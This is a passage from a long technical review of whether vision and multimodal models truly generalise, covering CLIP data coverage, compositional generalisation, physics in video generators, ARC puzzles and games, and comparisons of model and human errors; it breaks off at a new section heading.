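The difference between the first and last rows is 24.8 points. Other styles and sketches of unrelated things together accounted for 17.4 of these points, or 70%, without any added sketches from the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model in the near-duplicate experiment succeeded in the same way, by combining what it had learned about dogs with what it had learned about sketches.

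This kind of combination was unreliable. In the third row, the added sketches showed only classes that were not possible answers in the test. When Kempf and colleagues instead added sketches of classes that were possible answers, accuracy was only 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model may have learned a shortcut, labelling any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. The approach failed almost completely on very rough doodles. A model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. Doodles shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other styles, so what the model had learned from photographs of dogs probably did little to help it recognise doodles of them.

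Both explanations of CLIP's success are therefore partly right. CLIP doesn't need a close match to each test image in its training data, so it isn't just looking up answers. But it does much better on a style if its training data contains that style, and the older tests of sketches and renditions no longer measure how it handles an unfamiliar style.

### How many examples does a model need?

The same question arises for the objects in a picture. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. They counted a training example only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They needed both checks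 because captions are unreliable. In one collection, 36% of the captions had no concept in common with their images.

Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log<sub>10</sub>(*n*)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore raises accuracy by the same amount. If *a* and *b* are both 10 percentage points, a concept with 100 examples has an accuracy of 30%. It needs 1,000 examples to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

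This is a serious problem for rare concepts. For their size, the training collections contained almost no examples of more than two-thirds of the concepts. If developers collect ten times as many web images, a concept with 10 examples will have about 100, which is still very few. Using a different collection doesn't help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them.

Udandarao and colleagues checked whether close matches to the test images could explain the straight-line pattern. They removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test images and trained again. Accuracy fell, but the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained only on computer-generated images and captions.

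They then built a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Larger models seemed to be catching up, though, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each additional point on ImageNet.

The counts don't prove that rarity causes the errors, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, is easier to confuse with other snakes than a pizza is with other food. But the finding is evidence against taking "zero-shot" literally, since a model may have no labelled examples of a concept and still have seen it thousands of times with a caption. The model can still generalise from those examples to new pictures of the same thing, so its dependence on frequency doesn't mean it succeeds only by memorising.

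### Familiar things in unfamiliar company

A model would need far fewer examples if it could learn each object separately and then recognise any combination of them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test pictures whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. The model succeeded if the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture, was among its ten best guesses.

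CLIP models did nearly as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The researchers could predict success from how often each object appeared on its own, using the geometric mean of the counts:

*f*<sub>avg</sub> = (*f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, this average is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Adding 900 images of the rare object would raise the average to about 31,600, while getting the same increase from the common object would take nine million more images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects appear instead of just collecting more data.

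The definition of a new combination is generous, because a picture of a dog, a bicycle and a fountain can count as new even if the model has seen each pair of those objects together. The count also missed objects that captions left out, so some of the "new" combinations may have appeared in training pictures. A model can also sometimes find the right picture by recognising only its most distinctive object.

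Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the company an object keeps does matter. They generated pictures of many pairs of things and measured how strongly each pair of words went together in LAION's captions:

PMI = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

Here *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both. If each word is in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10. This measure correlated with CLIP's accuracy at 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14% between the most and least strongly associated pairs.

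These findings are compatible, because a model can handle a pairing it has never seen and still do better on common ones. But Qu and Xie's result makes it unlikely that CLIP learns each object entirely independently of its usual surroundings.

### Further training and withheld concepts

Engineers often train a CLIP model further on labelled images in several styles, then test it on a style missing from that further training. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the resulting success was already present before the further training. They first measured how well CLIP matched each test image to the text of its correct label. After the further training, the model almost always classified images with a good match correctly, but its accuracy on images with a poor match was close to zero in some cases.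 Whether the original training data contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor of accuracy.

The match partly measures whether CLIP could already give the right answer, so some correlation was inevitable. It is more revealing that every method tested did poorly on the badly matched images, and that recent methods did no better on them than older ones. Training data that covers the test isn't enough if the model failed to learn from it, and further training on other styles did little to fix this.

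A stricter test from October 2026 used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, joined a vision network trained on ImageNet to a language model with seven billion parameters. The vision network had learned to recognise pizzas and umbrellas, and the language model had learned the words for them. But the researchers removed these and several other concepts from the image-text pairs used to train the two parts to work together.

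The combined model named the withheld concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for the same model trained on all the pairs. It described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which counted as a failure because the answer lacked the word "pizza". The model had clearly received a good deal of information about the picture, but it lacked the ability to connect a familiar sight with a familiar word.

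Gideoni and colleagues expect larger models to have the same difficulty, because pictures and text contain different information. Their system named more of the withheld concepts than a much smaller version, which named only 1.2%, but the two also differed in design and training data. The larger system is small by current standards and based on a design from 2023, so we can't tell from it whether the difficulty persists in the leading models.

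### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train a large model on billions of images with one style fully excluded, and see whether it recognised images in that style as well as people do. If it did, coverage could not explain its success. Researchers would also need to train a second model on the same amount of data with the style included, to measure how much the exclusion reduced accuracy.

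Mayilvahanan and colleagues have done a small version of this. On most of the rendition tests, models trained without renditions consistently had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION samples, across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. If this figure rose towards 100% in much larger models, it would support the view that scale produces general knowledge of what things look like. If it stayed near 40%, scale would mostly be helping by making more styles familiar.

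It is hard to exclude every image that isn't natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set their classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, which could still leave more than a million others among the 57 million. In a collection of five billion, the same error rate would leave 100 million. The boundary between natural images and others is also unclear, since photographs contain tattoos, road signs and printed T-shirts. If a model failed despite such leftovers, that would be strong evidence that web-scale training succeeds by covering the test, but if it succeeded, the leftovers might be the reason unless the researchers could show that they had made no difference.

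## Can networks handle new combinations and new rules?

Even if training data covers every style and every object, it can't contain every arrangement of them, or every rule a new situation might follow. CLIP models matched pictures to captions almost as well when the combination of objects was new, but researchers can't easily be sure which combinations are new when they use web images. They have therefore also used computer-made scenes, simulated physics and invented puzzles, where they can decide what is left out of the training data.

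### Familiar animals on new backgrounds

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) asked how a network that has only seen penguins in the snow could recognise one in the desert. They used fairly realistic computer-generated images, each showing two animals in front of one of ten backgrounds. There were 32 kinds of animal, and each animal had one of five surfaces, such as blue, grass or stone.

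The researchers built three tests from these images. The first withheld some pairings of animals with backgrounds from the training data, the second withheld some pairings of animals with surfaces, and the third withheld some pairings of animals with each other. Every animal, background and surface still appeared in training. The networks divided their representation of each image into three parts, called slots, meant to describe the two animals and the background. A simple classifier predicted a label from each slot, and an answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

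The first networks they tested were encoders, which turn an image into a representation in a single pass. Some learned from labels, and others learned without labels by compressing images and rebuilding them. None had been trained beforehand.

| Pairings withheld from training | Accuracy on familiar pairings | Accuracy on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with backgrounds | almost 100% | 0% to 8% |
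| Animals with surfaces | almost 100% | 53% to 65% |
| Animals with other animals | almost 100% | 96% to 100% |

A score of 0% means that the networks almost never labelled the whole scene correctly. They may still have recognised parts of it, because one wrong label out of three was enough to fail. They had probably learned a shortcut, using the background as a clue to the animal.

New pairs of animals were easy, probably because the animals never overlapped. When nothing overlaps, each pixel depends on only one thing in the scene, so a network can process each area separately. The difficulty of a new combination therefore depends on how its parts affect each other's appearance.

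Brady and colleagues got higher accuracy on new backgrounds when they started from an encoder already trained on ImageNet, and higher still with DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which were trained on much larger datasets. The trend was similar but weaker for new surfaces. These encoders also differed in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. The pairings may also have been less new to encoders trained on web-sized datasets.

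### Searching for the scene behind an image

Brady and colleagues then tried an old idea about perception, which is to look for the scene that would have produced the image. This requires a decoder, a second network that generates an image from the slots.

A decoder can have an advantage with new combinations. Suppose, as a simplification, that the brightness of a pixel is the sum of a contribution from the animal, *a*, and one from the background, *b*:

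*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*)

If the pixel's value is 0.9 for a penguin in the snow, 0.7 for a camel in the snow and 0.4 for a camel in the desert, then its value for a penguin in the desert must be 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.6, even if no training image shows that combination.

Real images don't add up like this, because an animal hides whatever is behind it. The theory therefore allows the parts to interact in limited ways. In the simple case, the condition on the decoder is

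∂²*f* / ∂*a* ∂*b* = 0

which means that a change of background has the same effect on the pixel whichever animal is present. Engineers can build this into a decoder, or penalise violations during training, without knowing what the unseen images look like.

An encoder works in the opposite direction, turning 150,528 pixel values into a few slots. The equivalent condition on an encoder depends on the shape of the thin sheet that possible images occupy, and the training images cover only part of it. Brady and colleagues prove that when an image contains far more numbers than the scene has properties, the encoder's slopes and curvatures at any one image can be almost anything, so engineers have no general restriction to build in. This doesn't prove that encoders must fail, and the ones with large-scale pretraining did much better.

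There are two ways to use the decoder. The first is to search. The encoder makes a guess at the slots, the decoder draws the scene that this guess describes, and the system compares the drawing with the actual image, *x*. It then adjusts the slots to reduce the difference and draws again, for several hundred rounds, looking for

*z*\* = the *z* that minimises ‖*x* − *f*(*z*)‖²

The second way, called replay, happens before the test. The system shuffles slots from different training images, for example putting a penguin's slot with a desert's. The decoder, *f*, generates an image from the combined slots, *z*, and the encoder, *g*, learns to recover the slots from that image by minimising ‖*z* − *g*(*f*(*z*))‖².

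Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4% with no additional data, and search raised it further. Replay was impossible for new surfaces because a single slot described both the animal and its surface, so shuffling the slots couldn't produce a new combination such as a blue elephant. Search still clearly improved accuracy on these.

The mathematical condition seems to have contributed little to this. A more flexible decoder, which the researchers did not push to keep the parts separate, still reached 78.5% after replay. The slots may matter more, since a conventional decoder without them gained much less from search, though it also differed in its general design.

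Replay also assumes that any animal can appear on any background, which happens to be true of this collection. Brady and colleagues note that their images are simpler than real scenes, and that the theory might not hold for scenes with strong overlaps, complex shadows or reflections.

### Learning the laws of motion from video

If a decoder helps with new combinations, video generators might do well on new physical situations, since they have to produce every frame. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated videos of simple shapes. The videos showed a ball moving at a constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve under gravity. The researchers trained diffusion models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each type. Apart from a pretrained network that compressed the videos, the models started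 from scratch, so they could not have learned about moving balls from earlier training.

Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video and calculated the average error:

*e* = (1 / (*N* · *T*)) Σ |*v* − *v̂*|

Here *N* is the number of balls, *T* is the number of usable frames, *v* is the measured velocity and *v̂* is the correct velocity.

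For balls moving at a constant speed within the range seen in training, the best model had an error of 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring method gave an error of 0.010 even on the true videos. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

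Kang and colleagues found that the models copied the most similar training example instead of applying a general law. In one case, the training videos showed only fast balls, which moved both left and right because the researchers had added mirror images. Given three frames of a slow ball, a model could make it reverse direction, even though nothing in the scene would cause that. In another case, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, the model could turn it into a ball right after the first frames.

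The researchers tested pairs of conflicting properties and found that the models gave most weight to colour when matching a new case to old ones, followed by size, velocity and finally shape. This may help explain why objects in generated videos sometimes change shape.

The results were much better for new combinations. The researchers used a simulator with eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, that fall and hit one another. Each scene had a red ball and four of the eight types, which gives 70 possible sets. They kept ten sets for testing and trained the model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Even the smallest group included every pair of object types, so the test scenes were new combinations of interactions the model had already seen. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 sets, but only 10% when it had trained on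 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the improvement could be due to either variety or quantity.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately within a range without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence about what larger models can learn, because the largest model tested had only 456 million parameters and was trained on very narrow data. The test was also demanding. Kang and colleagues note that scientists took centuries to work out Newton's laws, whereas a child can combine everyday experiences to guess what will happen next.

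Larger video generators still seem to have this difficulty. *Apple-π* (2026) found that the generators did worse when several physical laws applied in turn, as when the speed of a falling object determines what happens in a later collision. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones with the same laws. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current generators have learned regularities that usually agree with physics, such as that objects fall, but that nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws.

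It is hard to test these models for copying because many of their videos are too poor to measure. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to test whether public video generators fall back on familiar cases when asked for unusual ones. In 110 attempts at a pendulum with a swing rate outside the normal range, one model, LTX-Video, produced only one clip that passed the checks.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

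Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never met. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing an input and the correct output. The solver then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input. Every puzzle follows a different rule, but the rules use only basic ideas that young children already have, such as objects and small numbers.

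In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first input might have a red shape of five cells on the left and a blue shape of three cells on the right, with only the red shape kept in the output. Several rules fit this pair, including "keep the red shape", "keep the leftmost shape" and "keep the largest shape". In the second pair, the output keeps a green shape of six cells on the left and removes a red shape of two cells on the right, which rules out "keep the red shape". In the third pair, the output keeps the larger shape, which is on the right, and this rules out "keep the leftmost shape". "Keep the largest shape" still fits all three pairs, so the solver applies it to the test grid.

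A rule can fit all the examples and still be wrong, because other rules always fit them too. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a system found rules that fitted every example for 106 of 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second, harder version of ARC. The rules gave the right answer on the test grid for at most 68 of those 106 puzzles. People choose the intended rule more reliably because they share a sense of which rules are natural. ARC therefore tests whether a system has similar preferences, as well as whether it can reason.

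People find the puzzles manageable. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version. In the 2025 competition, the best entry scored 24% on the second version, though it spent only 20 cents on each puzzle. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests.)

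### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 hand-made games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes.

The analysis found three common failures in the models of the time. They detected what an action did in one place but did not infer a general rule from it. They mistook the game for another from their training data. They sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked, so they failed on the next level.

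Scores were very low at first but then rose quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an early score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard test software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
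| GPT-6 Astra, software that preserves its reasoning | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 100% |

These figures reflect how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games it completes. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The best models have therefore passed typical human performance on a test that its designers built to be easy for people and hard for AI.

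Many other models have not. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second version but only 2.6% on the games. Skill at the earlier puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a system can discover rules through its own actions.

### Proposing, testing and revising a rule

*Schema* (2026) presents a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing down the rules of a game as a computer program. A language model tries some actions and keeps a record of each state of the game, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the action it took, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the state that followed. It then writes a program, *P*, that is meant to predict the next state. The system can test the program against everything that has happened so far by counting how often

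*P*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) = *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>

If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. It can also use the program to test a series of moves before making them in the game.

In one level of the game, the player has to move and rotate pieces until their connectors meet, without any pieces overlapping. The system, which expressed the rules as a program, completed the level in 279 actions, while a version that described the rules in ordinary prose needed 1,219. A program has to predict exactly what will happen, so the system can detect mistakes that would go unnoticed in a vague description.

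Revision can also make a program worse. In another game, moving a piece one cell to the left moved its reflection one cell to the right. An early program predicted this correctly, but a later revision moved the reflection two cells. When the method included a step that certifies programs, the final program correctly predicted 267 of 268 recorded moves.

A program that fits the whole record may still be wrong about something that has not happened yet. In one game, the player could refill a limited supply of energy at stations. As long as the player had used each station only once, "stations refill energy" and "stations refill energy once and then vanish" fit the record equally well. The system added the second rule only later in the game.

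A correct set of rules doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Memento 3* (2026) cites research on another system, Tycho, whose programs could get better at reproducing past moves without leading to better play, for example because the system had misidentified the aim of the game. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a different problem, in a language model that could state the rules of a game but didn't test them.

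The strongest models do something similar without a separate program. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

Solvers of the earlier puzzles also revise their answers. Some write a program for each puzzle and improve it until it reproduces all the examples. Others use test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters to fit the puzzle's examples before it answers. Chollet had criticised ordinary deep networks because their parameters stay fixed after training, and test-time training removes that limitation. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters, starts with an answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the second.

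### Were the rules really new?

Chollet and colleagues suspect that the leading models had been trained on ARC puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The test puzzles are private but resemble the public ones, so Chollet and colleagues think that training on enough public puzzles helps models solve the private ones, though they cannot say how much.

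Competitors also made their own practice puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the team that won the 2025 competition generated more than 100,000 by mixing concepts. Even with this practice, its system scored 24%, far below human performance.

A program called CompressARC starts with a small random network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle, with no other training data, looking for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of a set of puzzles from the first version of ARC and 4% of a set from the second. Some ARC rules can therefore be found without having seen anything similar, though this method can't yet find the harder ones.

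The strongest evidence that AI can produce something its training data lacked comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it gave to a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. The training data could not have contained these solutions, because nobody had found them, but it did contain many of the techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite methods in OpenAI's solutions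 to two completely unrelated problems, which is a new combination of familiar parts, though a far more difficult one than a penguin in the desert.

### Symbols instead of pixels

We can learn little about vision from either the mathematics or the ARC scores. A model receives an ARC grid as text, with a number for each cell, and OpenAI confirms that models receive the frames of the games the same way. A shape is then a group of equal numbers with exact edges. In a photograph, the same shape might be half in shadow and partly hidden, and a network has to find it before it can apply any rule.

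This doesn't necessarily make the test easier for the models, because a language model has to work out from a long string of numbers which cells lie above one another, while people see the grid as a picture. But because the model is given numbers, a perfect score is evidence of learning rules rather than learning to see.

OpenAI also lists several ordinary video games that GPT-5.6 Sol has played. For example, it finished Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see, and it completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Both are impressive, but neither required the model to work out the rules from scratch, because Pokémon FireRed is an old game with many guides on the web and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a well-known game.

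### How much does the software contribute?

A model plays the ARC games through software called a harness, which sends it each frame and passes its actions back. GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from two different harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The other also kept its private reasoning between actions and condensed the conversation when it got too long. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. (The 99.9% came from a lower setting.)

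OpenAI had investigated this problem in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

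Memory doesn't contain the rules of a game, and a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, so the software doesn't necessarily deserve part of the credit. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if they are available to all customers, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and testers report the settings and the cost.

The company Poetiq designed software (a harness) for the ARC puzzles that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the model's score on the second version of the test from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. Chollet and colleagues regard such harnesses as specific to one field, so people supplied some of the knowledge of how to approach the puzzles. They expect AI companies to build more general versions into their models.

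### One pass or repeated checks

Most failures with new combinations and rules occurred in networks that gave an answer without checking it. The encoders that missed penguins in the desert processed the image in a single pass. More computation is not enough unless it includes a check that can reveal the mistake. The video generators of Kang and colleagues took many steps to remove noise, but no step tested whether the ball's speed had stayed the same.

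In both search with a decoder and the programs in *Schema*, a system proposes an explanation, works out what it would produce, compares this with what actually happened and revises the explanation. The explanation is a set of slots in decoder search and a set of rules in *Schema*. A rule such as "the speed stays the same" applies to any speed, and the video generators failed to learn a rule that general. *Memento 3* mentions Code-as-World, a system that uses this approach for physical reasoning by writing a program, running it, drawing the result and checking it.

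These systems still depend on ordinary networks to propose rules. If the network never produces the right rule, testing can only reject the wrong ones. In *The Price of an Explanation*, the system also solved 25 fewer of the 120 puzzles when it had to give a rule that a program could check than when it was asked only for the answer.

Answers about a photograph are also harder to check than answers about a game or a proof. After every move in a game, the next state is visible, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. A system can check its answer about a photograph by redrawing the scene and comparing the result with the original, but only if its decoder can draw real scenes accurately, and Brady and colleagues describe scaling up their method as an open problem.

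Their search was also slow, taking up to 750 rounds, or about 2.7 minutes for a batch of 32 images (about five seconds per image). That is acceptable for sorting a photo archive, but not for a car approaching a baby in the road. Replay would suit the car better, because the system generates unusual scenes during training and afterwards needs only a single pass to recognise them.

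## Do current models see as people do, and where do they still fail?

The best models now recognise many kinds of damaged and unfamiliar images as accurately as people do. On the LAION-C benchmark, for example, they matched or beat the best human observers. But a model can be as accurate as a person while using different features. If a model relies on fur and a person relies on outlines, both might name 80% of one set of animal pictures correctly but score very differently on a set that hides the fur. To find such differences early, researchers check whether models and people make mistakes on the same images, and look for pictures that people recognise easily but models get wrong.

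### Mistakes on the same images

The usual measure is error consistency, which Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced in 2020. It starts from the share of images on which two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

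κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the expected agreement, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two observers' accuracies. Suppose each observer names 80 out of 100 images correctly. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 76 images, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They are both wrong on eight images, compared with the four expected by chance.

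A score of 1 means that two observers err on exactly the same images. Pairs of people average only about 0.39 on a standard collection of distorted images, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026). A model that averaged 0.39 with people would therefore match a person's errors about as well as another person does.

### Scaling images by how hard people find them

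Error consistency is informative only at the right level of difficulty. On clear photographs there are few mistakes to compare, and on unrecognisable ones everybody is guessing. It is also hard to say how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues dealt with both problems by measuring every distortion by its effect on people:

Δ = (*l*<sub>d</sub> − *l*<sub>u</sub>) / *s*<sub>u</sub>

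Here *l*<sub>d</sub> and *l*<sub>u</sub> are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, converted to the logit scale, and *s*<sub>u</sub> is the standard deviation for undistorted images. For example, if people's accuracy is 90% on clear images and 70% on blurred ones, the logits are about 2.20 and 0.85. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the score is −4.5. A noise level that also gives −4.5 counts as equally far from normal.

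Xu and colleagues applied this to human answers from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison. Xu's team grouped the distortions as reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance on the extreme images, so the team left these out when ranking the models.

The study tested 31 models of three types: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models such as CLIP that learn from captioned images. On the near images, the CLIP-style models and convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than the transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. On the far images, the mistakes of the CLIP-style models and transformers were about equally human-like, and those of the convolutional networks were less so. With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was almost zero.

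None of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The CLIP-style models trained on captions, but also on far more images than most of the others, so the comparison doesn't show that captions make a model more human-like. None of the models was a recent general-purpose one.

Measuring distance by how hard people find an image also changes what "unfamiliar" means. A photograph taken in thick fog is hard to recognise but not new to most people, while a cartoon in a style nobody has seen may be easy. The scale makes comparisons between people and models fairer, but it can't be used to tell whether a model has learned to handle something missing from its training data.

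### Between classifying and generating

Some researchers suggest that models make more human-like mistakes if they learn to generate images instead of classifying them. The evidence was hard to interpret because the generators also differed from the classifiers in size, design and training data. As Chang Ortega and colleagues note, Max Wolff and others showed in 2026 that an ordinary classifier gains part of the generators' advantage when fine detail is removed from its input images.

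Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the network's design, size and data the same and varied only the training goal. Their networks estimate the probability of an image *x* and its label *y* together, which splits into two parts:

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

The first part on the right rewards the network for giving the correct label, as in a classifier. The second rewards it for learning which images are likely, as in a generator. Apart from a factor that keeps the two parts at a similar scale, training maximises

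α · log *p*(*x*) + (1 − α) · log *p*(*y* | *x*)

so α = 0 gives a pure classifier and α = 1 a pure generator. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests. These included judging how glossy a surface looks, recognising distorted objects, and choosing between shape and texture when the two conflict.

The most human-like network was always a mixture. The best α ranged from 0.3 for using the same parts of an image as people do to 0.8 for being uncertain about the same images. The gloss test reversed an earlier finding that a generative network predicted people's judgements better than a classifier. The two networks in that earlier work had different designs. With the same design, the pure classifier beat the pure generator, and an equal mixture beat both.

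The result is more convincing at the classifier end than at the generator end. A pure generator never learns the labels and is bound to do badly on tests that require naming objects, so the researchers left it out of part of the shape-bias analysis. The mixtures' errors on distorted images were also less human-like than those of large generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had trained on much broader data. The mixtures reached a shape bias of almost 70%, compared with 90% for a ResNet-50 trained on an infant-like schedule. The training images therefore matter as well as the balance between the two goals.

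### Prediction and explanation

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, published online in 2022. They argue that scores like these can't show whether a network works like human vision. Many researchers had called deep networks the best models of how people recognise objects, because the networks best predicted human errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues answer that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, even though their mechanisms are entirely different.

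Bowers and colleagues think natural photographs make it easy to mistake a network that predicts brain activity for one that sees as the brain does, because features occur together in them. Faces, for example, share a shape but also tend to have similar colours and textures, so a network that responds to colour could predict the activity of a brain that responds to shape. To find out which feature matters, researchers have to change one feature at a time and see whether people and networks react in the same way. Psychologists have done this for more than a century, and according to Bowers and colleagues, deep networks explain almost none of their findings. Even when an experiment includes such changes, the popular Brain-Score benchmark averages the results, so the overall score doesn't show how well a network did on, for example, line drawings.

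Wichmann and Geirhos take a milder view in their 2023 review. They agree that prediction is only one quality of a good model and that networks don't yet explain much, and they call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of human object recognition. But they warn that object recognition may be too complicated for any simple model to predict well. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists' models can't recognise objects in natural photographs. So neither kind of model both predicts and explains human object recognition well, and a network may still be useful for predicting behaviour that nobody can yet explain.

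Even the predictions are less reliable than they look. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded neurons in seven monkeys that viewed 8,233 different photographs. They ran the same photographs through eight networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and fitted a linear formula to predict each neuron's response from a network's representation. Researchers usually test such a formula on a random selection of the photographs. Madan and colleagues instead tested it on the photographs with, for example, the highest contrast or the strongest colours, after fitting it to the rest.

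The formulas then had between 20% and 66% of their usual predictive power, measured by the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses. Predictions got worse the more the test photographs differed from those used for fitting. The match between network and brain failed to carry over, rather than the networks' ability to recognise unfamiliar images, since they had probably seen plenty of vivid photographs in training. The fitting may also be partly at fault, because a linear formula with many weights can extrapolate badly even if network and brain represent images in similar ways.

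### Objects in unusual poses

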